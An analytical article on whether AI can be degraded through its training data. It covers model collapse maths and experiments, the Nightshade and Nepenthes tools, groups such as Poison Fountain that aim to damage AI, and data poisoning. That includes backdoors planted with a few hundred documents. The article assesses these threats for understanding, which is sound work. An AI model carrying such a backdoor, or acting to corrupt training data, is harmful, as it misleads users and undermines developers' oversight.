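# Can AI systems be defeated by feeding them their own data? Model collapse, data poisoning and their limits

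## How models learn from data, and the idea of turning that against them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers fit the program to a very large body of text, most of it from the public web, instead of writing its knowledge in by hand. They build image generators in much the same way from captioned pictures.

People who want to stop or hinder AI have hoped to exploit this dependence on data through *model collapse* and *data poisoning*. Model collapse is the degradation of models trained, over several generations, on the output of earlier models. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Data poisoning is the deliberate placement of material in training data to change what a model learns. Whether people can use either against AI depends on how text gets from a web page into a model.

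### From a web page to a released model

Developers begin work on a language model by collecting data. A crawler is a program that downloads a web page, follows its links to download more pages, and repeats this across much of the web. A site owner can publish a file named robots.txt asking crawlers to keep out, but crawlers can ignore it. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, some companies ignore such requests or find ways around them, and the names of the bots often change. Developers also add books, computer code, licensed archives and, increasingly, synthetic data, which is text that a model has produced.

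Developers then filter the data, because a raw crawl contains a lot of poor material, such as navigation menus, advertising, spam and duplicate pages. They remove near-duplicates, apply simple rules (such as dropping pages with too many repeated lines) and use small models to score each page for quality. They also decide how much weight to give each source. These filters are mainly meant to remove ordinary junk, but deliberately planted junk has to get past them too.

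What remains goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, units of about four characters of English on average. The model itself consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which together assign a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

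where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens in order. The training program takes a passage from the corpus, compares the model's prediction with the token that really follows, and shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have been more probable. It does so over trillions of tokens. One page therefore moves the weights very little, and other pages on the same subject may push them the other way.

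A pretrained model can continue text but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as a set of good answers to questions. They then test the result and release a version that stays fixed.

A deployed model's weights do not change when it processes a user's message. The message goes into a temporary input, which the model uses to compute a reply. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, the software around the model has usually saved some notes and put them back into the input. Pasting a chatbot's answers back into the chat window all day therefore does nothing to the model. The company may use such conversations to train a later version, but the text must first pass through collection and filtering like any other training data.

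Much of the popular evidence for poisoning seems to involve retrieval instead, in which software finds documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to read. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked the journalist first among the profession's hot-dog eaters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. Schneier presents this as a case of poisoned training data, but the chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up, because a developer needs far longer than a day to train and release a large model. Retrieval probably also explains an incident in AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), where DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such falsehoods can harm people who believe them, but they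 don't change the model, and they disappear when the search software stops returning the page.

### The idea and its advocates

The argument for attacking AI through its data is that models will get worse if they are trained on their own outputs, or on corrupted data, instead of genuine data. Developers need new text to train newer models, and much of it is on the web, where anyone can publish. As people fill the web with the output of existing models, each new model learns in part from earlier ones and picks up their mistakes. Opponents can add to this by publishing corrupted versions of the data developers value most, such as computer code with errors in it. They don't need access to a company's machines, because the company's own crawler collects what they publish.

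Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as generally considered irreversible and recovery from it as nearly impossible. This claim is contested, and even if it holds for the collapsed model, a developer who has kept an older model and the older data can go back to them.

The idea of feeding junk to crawlers may be older than language models. A reader commenting on OSnews' *Nepenthes* recalls, without giving a source, a 1990s script called "webpoison" that led email spammers' bots through endless bogus pages. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) gave an early detailed account of how the public could use data to put pressure on technology companies. It defines data leverage as the power that comes from computing technologies' dependence on human-generated data. The public could exert it by withholding data (a "data strike"), contributing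 harmful data, or giving good data to a competitor. In one example of poisoning, someone who dislikes pop music leaves a pop playlist running in an empty room so that the service recommends pop to other people who dislike it. In another, the browser extension AdNauseam clicks on every advertisement, which makes the record of clicks useless.

Vincent and colleagues wanted the public to interfere with a company's systems until the company gave way on matters such as privacy or profit sharing. They thought a small group might have a huge effect, but that it would face a constant arms race with the company's data scientists and perhaps prosecution under computer-fraud law. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) brought the argument to a wider public. It cited the researchers' simulations, which found that if 30% of a film recommender's users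 went on strike, the accuracy of its recommendations could fall by 50%. That figure is for withheld data, not poisoned data, and it does not carry over easily to language models. A recommender needs a steady supply of its own users' ratings, while the developer of a language model already has a copy of many years of the web, which later protests cannot remove.

Artists took up poisoning in 2023. Axios' *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023) described Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago that alters an image so that a model misidentifies it during training. Axios saw it as a way to penalise developers who use work without permission or payment. The same researchers had made Glaze, which a single artist can use to protect a personal style. TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping, is now available* called Nightshade the offensive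 tool of the two, which works best when a group of artists acts together. In a statement included in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), the researchers wrote that their goal was "not to break models" but to make unlicensed training so expensive that developers would rather pay for a licence.

Website owners have more mixed motives. Around the start of 2025, a programmer using the pseudonym Aaron B released Nepenthes, a tarpit that leads crawlers into an endless set of generated pages. Owners can use it to keep crawlers away from their real content or to waste AI companies' computing power. Aaron B told 404 Media that boycotts and votes no longer worked and that those in power had to feel "real pain". OSnews doubted that Nepenthes would do much to stop the crawlers but recommended it anyway because it found the idea cathartic.

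Since the beginning of 2026, some groups have openly aimed to damage AI. Futurism reported in January that the people behind Poison Fountain, a project that supplies faulty code for crawlers to pick up, want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they see these as a threat to the human species. The Reddit group r/poison, which also started in January, had 46,000 followers in August, according to AdNews. The movement aims to feed future systems bad material "until they become less useful", according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. It also has an academic defence of sorts in *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* (Tanner, Vered and Cadman, 2026), which asks whether poisoning belongs with older forms of protest and sabotage. States may be interested too. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco,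 2026) treats corrupting data as a possible military strategy.

### Three routes that are easy to confuse

"Feeding AI its own data" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them says little about the others. Xie and Hu offer a formula that helps to keep them apart. They write the training data of generation t (one round of training a model and sampling new data from it) as a mixture:

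Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) · D₀ + λₜ · pₜ

Here D₀ is the distribution of human data, pₜ is the distribution of the current model's output, and λₜ is the share of the mixture that comes from the model. The developer trains the next model on Dₜ, then repeats the process.

In a closed loop, λ equals 1, and each generation after the first learns only from the output of the one before. The best-known laboratory demonstrations of model collapse use this arrangement or something near it. Only a party that controls the whole training set can create a closed loop. In practice that means the developer, since an outsider cannot force a company to throw away its archive of human text.

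Flooding a shared corpus means raising λ from outside, to some value between 0 and 1, by filling the web with machine-made text. Ordinary people do this every day, without coordinating, when they publish chatbot output. A deliberate attack, however, would take an enormous amount of text. If a developer has 10 trillion tokens of human text, an attacker would have to get about 1.1 trillion tokens past the filters to make up a tenth of the final corpus. That is about 1.1 billion pages of a thousand tokens each.

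The formula does not apply to planting a few harmful documents. The attacker writes or designs these documents to teach the model something specific, such as a falsehood or a backdoor (a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger). They can make up a tiny share of the corpus. The civil-disobedience essay reprinted by SoylentNews gives a figure of only 250 documents for a model of any size, but that figure comes from an experiment with one narrow planted behaviour and does not measure general decline. Xie and Hu make a similar distinction between poisoning, in which someone crafts malicious samples to achieve a goal, and collapse, which arises from unintended drift.

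Advocates often promise that one method will produce the effect of another. Aaron B offered users of the tarpit Nepenthes an option to fill its pages with babble, "hopefully accelerating model collapse", and Hackaday's *Trap Naughty Web Crawlers In Digestive Juices With Nepenthes* (2025) also mentions this hope. The United Nations University's *Beyond robot.txt* lists collapse as a possible result of tarpits too. The babble comes from a Markov generator, a simple program that strings words together according to which words tend to follow which in a sample text. It is not the output of the model under attack, or of any model like it, so the results on closed loops do not apply to it, and it has to be judged as a kind of flooding with nonsense.

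### What any such attack has to achieve

For an outsider to damage a model through its training data, five things must all be true.

1. A developer collects the material. For anything on the open web this is often easy: 404 Media mentions a site of billions of linked pages that OpenAI's training bot visited more than 3 million times in one day. But a visit shows only that the bot downloaded the pages.
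2. The material survives filtering. If a company finds poisoned data and deletes it, Vincent and colleagues observe, the poisoning "reduces" to a data strike, and all the company loses is that data.
3. The material is of a kind or an amount that does harm. Text can get into the corpus and change nothing of importance, because far more text points the other way.
4. The harm persists through later training. Pretraining on other data follows the bad passage, and fine-tuning follows pretraining, and either may wear away what the model picked up.
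5. The developer cannot undo it, whether by going back to an older version, by removing the material and training again, or by correcting the fault directly.

All five conditions are less likely to hold together than any one of them is to hold alone. If each held half the time, independently of the rest, all five would hold together about once in 32 attempts. This calculation is only an illustration, and it understates the attacker's chances in one respect, because publishing a web page costs almost nothing and an attacker can try again as often as he likes.

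In another way, it makes the attacker's task look easier than it is, because the conditions conflict. Gross nonsense would do the most harm per page if a model learned from it, but it is also the easiest thing to filter out. A reader of the OSnews article raised this objection to Nepenthes, arguing that its pages were so uniform that a simple search pattern would catch them, and that more realistic pages would slip through more easily but do less harm as training text. Documents that teach one precise falsehood or one hidden trigger avoid this problem better, since they can look normal. But their effect is narrow, because a model with one planted fault may work perfectly well in every other respect.

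How far along the chain an attack needs to get depends on what the attacker wants. If a company detects an artist's altered pictures and discards them, they have not poisoned anything, but the company is no longer training on them, which may be all the artist wanted. For Poison Fountain, the same outcome is a defeat. Attackers will also find it hard to tell whether their data poisoned the model or was discarded. People who publish poisoned pages can count crawler visits but cannot see what happened to the text afterwards, and Vincent told MIT Technology Review that only the company really knows how far such a campaign has affected its system.

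## Deciding what would count as defeat

Even someone who could watch a company's training runs would have to decide what to look for. A damaged model might make more mistakes of every kind, lose only rare facts, or give nearly the same answer to everyone. It might perform as well as before but cost more to train. Researchers have used the term "model collapse" for several of these outcomes, so a report that models collapse could refer to a chatbot that writes gibberish or one that has become slightly worse on obscure subjects.

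### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, manually reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Many of the papers included no explicit definition, and some switched between definitions without notice. Several definitions rely on test error, a model's error on real data that was not used to train it. The examples in the table are invented.

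| What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|
| Test error rises catastrophically | A model that answered nine questions in ten correctly now answers three in ten correctly |
| Test error rises at all | Wrong answers go from 10% to 10.1% |
| Test error grows without bound | Estimates of house prices are off by £1,000 in one generation, £2,000 in the next, and so on without end |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | An image generator draws almost the same dog every time |
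| Extra data brings a different gain than before (a change in the scaling law) | Doubling the data used to cut the error by a tenth and now cuts it by a hundredth |
| Distinct groups in the data vanish or merge | A generator trained on cats and dogs draws animals halfway between the two |
| The tails, or rare cases, vanish | A medical model still knows the common diseases but has lost a rare one |
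| Output appears that has no basis in the real data | A model describes customs that no human text contains or would support |

These outcomes need not occur together. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues imagine a population in which 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has about an 82% chance of containing no red hats. A model trained on such a sample would never mention red hats, but it would be right about 99% of the population, so a test of overall accuracy would hardly show the loss.

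Schaeffer and colleagues describe how two teams disagreed about the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues had trained an image generator on faces while its own output accumulated in the training data. By the fifth generation, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures had doubled, and then it levelled off. They called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, including Schaeffer, counted only error that grows without bound, so they concluded from the plateau that accumulating data had avoided collapse. Both readings matter to an attacker, because the doubled distance is a real loss of quality, but the plateau means that more of the same material would do little further harm.

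Nobody has settled the matter since. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still describes the field as lacking a general definition.

### The choice of baseline

A claim that a model has got worse also depends on what it is compared with. Researchers may compare it with the previous generation, a model trained on the same amount of real data, or a model that had no extra data.

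Suppose a developer trains a model on one batch of human text. In each later generation, the developer keeps all the earlier data, adds a batch of model output the same size as the first batch, and trains a new model. The developer tests every model on the same 900 questions about common subjects and 100 about rare ones. The bottom row gives the result for a model trained on six batches of human text, as much data as generation 5 used. All the numbers are invented.

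| Model | Wrong on common subjects | Wrong on rare subjects | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 (human text only) | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Generation 1 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Generation 2 | 72 | 50 | 122 |
| Generation 3 | 68 | 56 | 124 |
| Generation 4 | 66 | 59 | 125 |
| Generation 5 | 65 | 60 | 125 |
| Six batches of human text | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Generation 5 does as well as generation 4 and slightly better than generation 0, but a model trained on six batches of human text would do much better, with 80 wrong answers instead of 125. A researcher who defines collapse as any rise in error "compared to training with real data alone" could therefore reach either verdict, depending on how much real data the comparison model gets. One who requires error to grow without bound would see no collapse, since the total has levelled off. One who looks at the tails would see serious damage,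 because errors on rare subjects have doubled, even though improvement on common subjects has kept the total down.

The previous generation is the weakest of the three baselines for detecting slow damage. In the table, the total never rises by more than two from one generation to the next, so a developer who checked only the latest increase might ignore it. Burden and colleagues worry about this kind of steady deterioration, which people may not notice.

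The natural baseline for judging an attack is the model the developer would have trained without it. A developer who has to throw out all the new text to get rid of the hostile material is back at generation 0. The loss is greater if machine-made text has displaced new human writing that would have improved the model. Burden and colleagues consider current methods of detecting synthetic text not very effective. They expect developers to want text collected before generative AI spread in 2022, which established companies already hold and newcomers may struggle to get. A flood of synthetic text could therefore hurt a new company more than the large ones that most opponents of AI have in mind.

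### Average results and single runs

Each generation of models trains on a random sample of the previous generation's output, so two runs of the same experiment can end differently. The average result over many runs may then be close to the result of hardly any single run.

Average variety across all possible runs can stay constant even when most runs lose nearly all of theirs. Suppose a score for the variety of a model's output starts at 1, and in each generation a coin toss decides whether it rises or falls by half. The average score stays at 1, because the rises and falls balance. But one rise and one fall together multiply the score by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a run with ten of each ends at about 0.06. Most long runs shrink towards zero, while a few grow large enough to keep the average at 1.

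Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, found this pattern in a simple statistical loop. They fitted a bell curve to 100 numbers, drew 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, and repeated the process. The curve's variance, which measures its spread, started at 1. Across 10,000 runs of the loop, the variance had fallen to 0.05 or less in about 10% of runs after 100 generations, and in more than 70% after 500. Yet the average squared error in the variance after 500 generations was above 12,000, because the variance had grown very large in rare runs. In the most extreme run it passed 10,000, giving a squared error of about 100 million, which alone adds about 10,000 to the average. A reader who saw only the average would expect highly varied output, but most runs had lost nearly all their variety.

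Xu and colleagues argue that the single run is what matters for language models, since nobody can afford to train thousands of sequences of them and take the average. They define collapse as follows:

lim (n → ∞) lim (T → ∞) P(‖θ̂_T − θ*‖ ≥ δ) = 1, for some δ > 0

Here θ* is the true parameters of the data, θ̂_T is the model's estimate of them after T generations, and n is the size of the original dataset. A process collapses if, even when n is very large, the estimate is almost certainly at least a distance δ from θ* after enough generations. This definition is useful for proofs but less useful for judging an attack, because it sets no limit on the number of generations and δ could be too small for any user to notice.

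Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, shows that looking at single runs doesn't settle the dispute over definitions either. Ott proves that in a similar loop with samples of constant size, the distance between the fitted curve and the original settles at a finite value in almost every run, even though its average over all runs grows without bound. Ott concludes that this loop avoids collapse in the sense of unbounded error. But in the same runs the variance shrinks to zero, so the generator ends up with only one possible output, which makes it useless even though its error is finite.

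### How realistic the catastrophic scenarios are

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the worst predictions depend on conditions that companies do not create. Many of the alarming experiments delete all earlier data after each generation, whereas developers keep their old data and add to it. Developers also use more computing power for each new model, filter their data better and collect more of it. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that test error under these conditions will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without bound.

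They also estimate how long total collapse would take. In the simplest model, which repeatedly resamples a list of possible outcomes, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of variety. They conclude that with a dataset the size of the public web, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. This estimate is reassuring only about total collapse. Rare material can start to disappear in the first generation, because an item that appears once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random resample of the same size.

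Schaeffer and colleagues accept much of this. They expect some rare cases and distinct groups to disappear, though they cannot predict how many or how quickly. They think scaling laws may change, and they know of no work that connects keeping old data to any measure of collapse other than test error. Their optimism about accumulating data therefore does not extend to rare cases, and it relies partly on studies by members of their own team.

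Even for overall error, the optimistic results depend on assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models trained on accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero, if some standard statistical assumptions hold. It also gives artificial examples in which those assumptions fail and collapse comes arbitrarily fast. Dohmatob and colleagues, who study what they call strong model collapse, are more pessimistic about any lasting share of synthetic data.

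The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest, and not everyone who warns of model collapse expects a catastrophe. In *The Collapse of GPT*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Yarin Gal calls model collapse an important consideration but not the imminent disaster that some news coverage describes. Gal co-authored the 2024 *Nature* paper that brought the problem to wide attention, and he wants companies to avoid training on their own models' output. Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the position paper, warns in the same article that losing the tails of the data distribution could erase minorities from a model's output.

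Burden and colleagues argue for precaution. They admit that nobody knows how badly synthetic text will affect future models, but they want lawmakers to act before the harm appears because they expect it to become harder to repair with time. Schaeffer and colleagues call a similar argument valid. These arguments support protecting clean data, but they are not evidence that an attacker would succeed by flooding the web with synthetic text.

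### A scale for judging an attack

Five outcomes cover most of what attackers hope for. They are listed here from the broadest damage to the model to the narrowest, but narrower damage can sometimes do people more harm.

1. The new model is unusable. It writes gibberish or gives everyone the same answer, and the developer cannot release it. Catastrophic error and vanishing variance both belong here. This comes closest to what the people behind Poison Fountain want.

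2. The new model has lower general ability. It makes more mistakes on ordinary tasks than it would have made without the attack. The size of the loss matters: if it is smaller than the usual improvement between two releases, the attack has only slowed progress.

3. The new model has lost rare knowledge. Its overall scores barely change, and a developer would need a separate test of rare subjects to find the gap. The loss falls mainly on people with an uncommon illness or a language with few speakers, and the company may lose few customers.

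4. The new model has one planted behaviour. None of the eight definitions describes this well, because a model with a hidden backdoor can score normally on every general test. The backdoor could still be more dangerous to users than a small drop in ability.

5. The new model is as good as it would have been but costs more. Yunzhen Feng of New York University told Communications of the ACM that developers who carelessly mix real and synthetic data can still reach similar performance, but need much more data, computing power and money. Users would notice nothing. For the makers of Nightshade, who want unlicensed training to cost more than a licence, a large enough increase would be a success.

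## What a closed loop does to a model

The best-known account of what happens in a closed loop is *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), a preprint later revised and published in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). It divides the decline into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original data distribution. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and usually has much less variety.

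### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. They consider statistical error the main one. It arises because any finite sample can miss rare cases, like the red hats in Burden and colleagues' example.

Another error comes from the limits of the model class, the range of patterns that a type of model can represent. If a town has many toddlers and pensioners but hardly anyone in between, a model that can only describe ages with a single bell curve will put the typical resident in their late thirties, however many records it is trained on.

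The remaining error comes from the training procedure. Even with unlimited data and the capacity to represent it perfectly, a model may end up slightly wrong because the training algorithm is biased towards some solutions over others.

These errors compound because the next generation is trained on them as if they were facts. In the town example, the second model receives records full of people in their thirties and learns that such people are common. If sampling and training were perfect, the damage would stop there, since the second bell curve would copy the first exactly. In practice, each generation adds new sampling errors, and a flaw in the training procedure can push every generation in the same direction.

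A more flexible model does not necessarily help. It can fit the real data more closely, but it can also fit the random quirks of a particular sample. If it gives a high probability to something that no real data support, the next generation will train on many examples of it.

Knowing the types of error is not enough to predict how fast a particular model will decline. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (November 2025) still described a detailed explanation of the degradation as elusive.

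### A bell curve that narrows

Statistical error is the easiest of the three to calculate. In a bell-curve loop like the one Xu and colleagues ran, each generation draws n numbers from a curve with centre μ and variance σ². If the program fits the next curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable, the new centre is their average, x̄, and the new variance is their average squared distance from x̄. The data follow a bell curve and the fitting is exact, so the finite sample is the only source of error.

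The new variance tends to be slightly too small, because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true centre:

(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right-hand side averages σ² and the second averages σ²/n, so the expected new variance is σ²(1 − 1/n). With n = 1, the new curve has no width. With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of the original.

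A typical run ends much lower than the average of 0.37, at about 0.13. The variance changes by a random amount each generation, usually within about 14% either way. As in the earlier coin-toss example, a 14% rise and a 14% fall together leave 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the variance, a loss of about 1% per generation. Adding the average loss of 1% makes about 2% per generation, and 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13. Roughly three runs in four end below the average.

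Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n to correct the estimate. The expected variance then stays at its original value, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 0.36 after 100 generations, because the random rises and falls still multiply. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1, whether or not the original data follow a bell curve. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that biased estimates also worsen the decline in deep generative models, and that removing the bias slows it.

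The curve's centre also drifts. When n = 100, it moves by about a tenth of the current standard deviation each generation. The loop eventually produces a narrow spike in the wrong place. Without the n − 1 correction, the spike ends up about as far from the original centre as a single number drawn from the original data would be.

A larger sample slows all this down. The expected variance takes about 0.69 × n generations to halve, which is 69 generations for n = 100 but 690,000 for n = 1 million. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved a general limit on how long the curve can stay wide:

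P(σₜ > ε) ≤ (σ₀/ε) · exp(−t/(4n − 1))

Here σ₀ is the original standard deviation, σₜ is the standard deviation after t generations, and ε is any threshold. With n = 100, the formula gives at least a 90% chance that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its original value after about 1,840 generations. The chance actually reaches 90% sooner, after roughly 1,000 generations with the n − 1 correction and 400 without it. In every case, the time grows in proportion to n. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow with the huge datasets that developers use, provided that real models fit their data nearly as well as these simple estimates do.

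### How rare words disappear

A similar calculation works for text. Suppose a model only counts how often each word occurs in a corpus of n words, then generates a new corpus by drawing n words at the same rates. A word that occurs k times has a probability of k/n of being drawn each time, so the chance that it is missing from the whole new corpus is

(1 − k/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵏ

When a model generates a dataset the same size as the one it was trained on, a word that occurred once in the original has a 37% chance of being missing from the new one. The chance is 14% for a word that occurred twice and 0.7% for a word that occurred five times. The next model, trained only on the new dataset, gives a missing word a probability of zero, so the word can never return.

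Suresh and colleagues worked out how long words last. For a rare word in a large corpus, the chance of surviving t generations is close to 1 − exp(−k · gₜ), where g₁ = 1 and each later value is gₜ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₜ). The value of gₜ always lies between 1/t and 3/t, so a word that is ten times as common lasts about ten times as long. The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Times the word occurs in the original text | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
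|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 58% | 9% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 86% |

As some words disappear, the surviving ones become more common. A word that occurred once and is still present after ten generations will occur about six times on average. A reader of the tenth corpus would find fewer different words, but nothing obviously wrong with the ones that remain.

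Suresh and colleagues checked their predictions on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by producing a million tokens in each generation. The predicted number of distinct tokens was close to the actual number, even for models that took the preceding words into account. The proof covers only models that draw each word separately.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that total collapse would take an enormous number of generations. By then, a single word would fill the entire corpus. Shumailov and colleagues show that each word's chance of being that word equals its share of the original text.

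A neural language model gives every possible token at least a small probability, so it can sometimes produce a word missing from its latest training data. If developers start from the previous model's weights instead of training from scratch, the new model may also keep some knowledge that the latest text no longer contains. But a model trained from scratch cannot learn an isolated fact, such as the birthplace of an obscure composer, if no document mentions it any more.

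### The language-model experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested these ideas on OPT-125m, a language model that Meta had released. Its 125 million parameters, or weights, made it small even in 2023. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* says today's leading models probably have trillions.

The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m on Wikitext-2, which contains about two million tokens. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then fine-tuned the next generation on these continuations, which formed a dataset the same size as the original. They repeated this until they had nine generations trained on synthetic text, and ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

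The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text held out for testing. Before any fine-tuning, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115. Fine-tuning on real text lowered this to 34, which means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. In the closed loop, the paper reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These figures are almost certainly increases over 34, because the chart of the runs has a scale from 35 to 60.

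At a perplexity of about 60, the model had lost a large part of what it had learned from the real text, but it still predicted Wikipedia text much better than it had before any fine-tuning.

The models' output looks worse than you would expect from these numbers. In the paper's example, the prompt is a passage about who designed medieval church towers. Generation 0, which was trained on real text, continues with muddled remarks about church architecture. Generation 1 mentions a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 writes a long list of languages, and generation 9 lists jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The authors chose this single example, so it cannot show how often the output was this bad.

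A broader check used generation 0 to score passages written by later models. With each generation, more of the passages had a high probability under generation 0, as would happen if rare material were being lost. The later models also added errors of their own, producing some passages that generation 0 would almost never have written.

The generated text was full of repeated phrases, so the researchers tested whether repetition was the cause by rerunning the experiment with a penalty for it. The models did even worse, and perplexity rose to about twice its original value. The penalty had forced the models to choose less suitable words, and the next generation learned from those choices.

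In another version, the researchers added a random 10% of the original data to every generation's training set. They call the loss of performance minor, and the scale on the chart for this version runs only from 32 to 42. But they also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original data.

Even without this 10%, the experiment was not a completely closed loop. Every generation continued the same blocks of real Wikipedia text, which pulled the output back towards the original subjects. The researchers also started each new generation from whichever model did best on a separate set of real text, and they say that collapse could be even stronger in practice.

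The way the models generated text probably had the opposite effect. They used beam search, which tracks the five most probable continuations and picks the best one at the end. This removes unusual wording in each generation, no matter how large the dataset is. It may help explain why the decline was visible within nine generations, even though the formulas for bell curves and word counts predict that a large dataset would lose variety very slowly.

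The researchers' evidence on language models comes from fine-tuning one small model, not from training a large one from scratch in a closed loop. They write that they could easily repeat their experiments at a larger scale but decided against it because of the carbon emissions.

### Image generators and the preference for quality

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the image generator StyleGAN2 from scratch on 70,000 photographs of faces. They also trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, from scratch on 60,000 handwritten digits. In the closed loop, each later generation trained on the same number of images, all generated by the previous generation. The researchers called the resulting decline Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease, which cattle can catch by eating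 the remains of infected cattle.

The researchers measured quality and diversity separately. For quality they used precision, which is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones. For diversity they used recall, which is roughly the share of real images that resemble something the model can generate. A generator that keeps producing the same realistic face has high precision and almost no recall.

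When the models generated images without favouring any particular kind, both measures fell. A cross-hatched pattern appeared on the faces and became more visible with every generation. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be a fingerprint of the network's design, in which case more images of the same kind would not remove it. The digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

People who use image generators often prefer good pictures to varied ones. Many generators have a setting that makes the output more typical, which avoids strange results but also leaves out unusual faces or scenes. The researchers call this setting λ, where 1 means faithful sampling and 0 means producing only the most typical images. With λ at 0.7 for the faces and 0.5 for the digits, precision rose, but recall fell faster than with faithful sampling. The overall distance between the generated and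 real images still grew.

With λ at 0.8, the digits stayed realistic, but the model came close to drawing only one version of each. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* describes this as a collapse around individual, high-quality images. Someone looking at the pictures one at a time might notice nothing wrong.

The bell curve shows why favouring typical output is so damaging. If each generation samples from a curve with variance λσ² instead of σ², the variance shrinks by the factor λ every time, in addition to any loss from the finite sample. With λ = 0.7, only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, remains after five generations. This happens whether n is a hundred or a billion. More data can make the statistical error as small as a developer likes, but it does nothing about this loss. (The setting works differently in each type of image generator, so the 17% does not carry over to the faces.)

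The simpler models in the same paper declined far more slowly. With faithful sampling, a model made of 25 bell curves lost its clusters gradually over 2,000 generations, whereas the face generator had visibly deteriorated by the fifth. Images are much harder to learn than bell curves, so their statistical error is also larger, but the contrast still suggests that flaws in the networks and their training did much of the damage.

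Alemohammad and colleagues describe the fully closed loop as a worst case that resembles only niche uses, such as training a model on its own best pictures. But they also say that hand-picking images favours quality over diversity. People who publish only their best generated pictures therefore make the synthetic part of the web less varied than the models' full output. The effect on the next model depends on how much real data it also receives.

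### What later experiments found

The 2023 experiments used models now far behind the state of the art, but later researchers have found the same basic effect. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* repeated the loop for ten generations with OPT-125m and slightly less than half of Wikitext-2. It also tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model of about the same size. In both cases, a single model trained on its own output became much worse at predicting real text.

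The larger OPT-350m, with 350 million parameters, started out better than OPT-125m but deteriorated more sharply in later generations, possibly because larger models learn the faults in poor data more thoroughly. The experiment compared only two small models, so it provides little evidence about models thousands of times larger.

To test whether beam search had caused the decline, the study also tried random sampling at several temperatures. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be chosen. A low temperature of 0.5 made almost no difference. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the single model did worse in the early generations and better in the later ones, for a small improvement overall. Beam search therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the sampling still chose only from the 50 most probable tokens at each step, so the test did not completely remove the preference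 for typical text.

Work on image models had also found ways to limit the decline but not prevent it. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigation, in which later models are worse than the first but stop getting worse, from prevention, in which they stay at least as good as the first. It reports that earlier research had found no way to prevent decline in a closed loop without outside information, such as a check on which images to keep.

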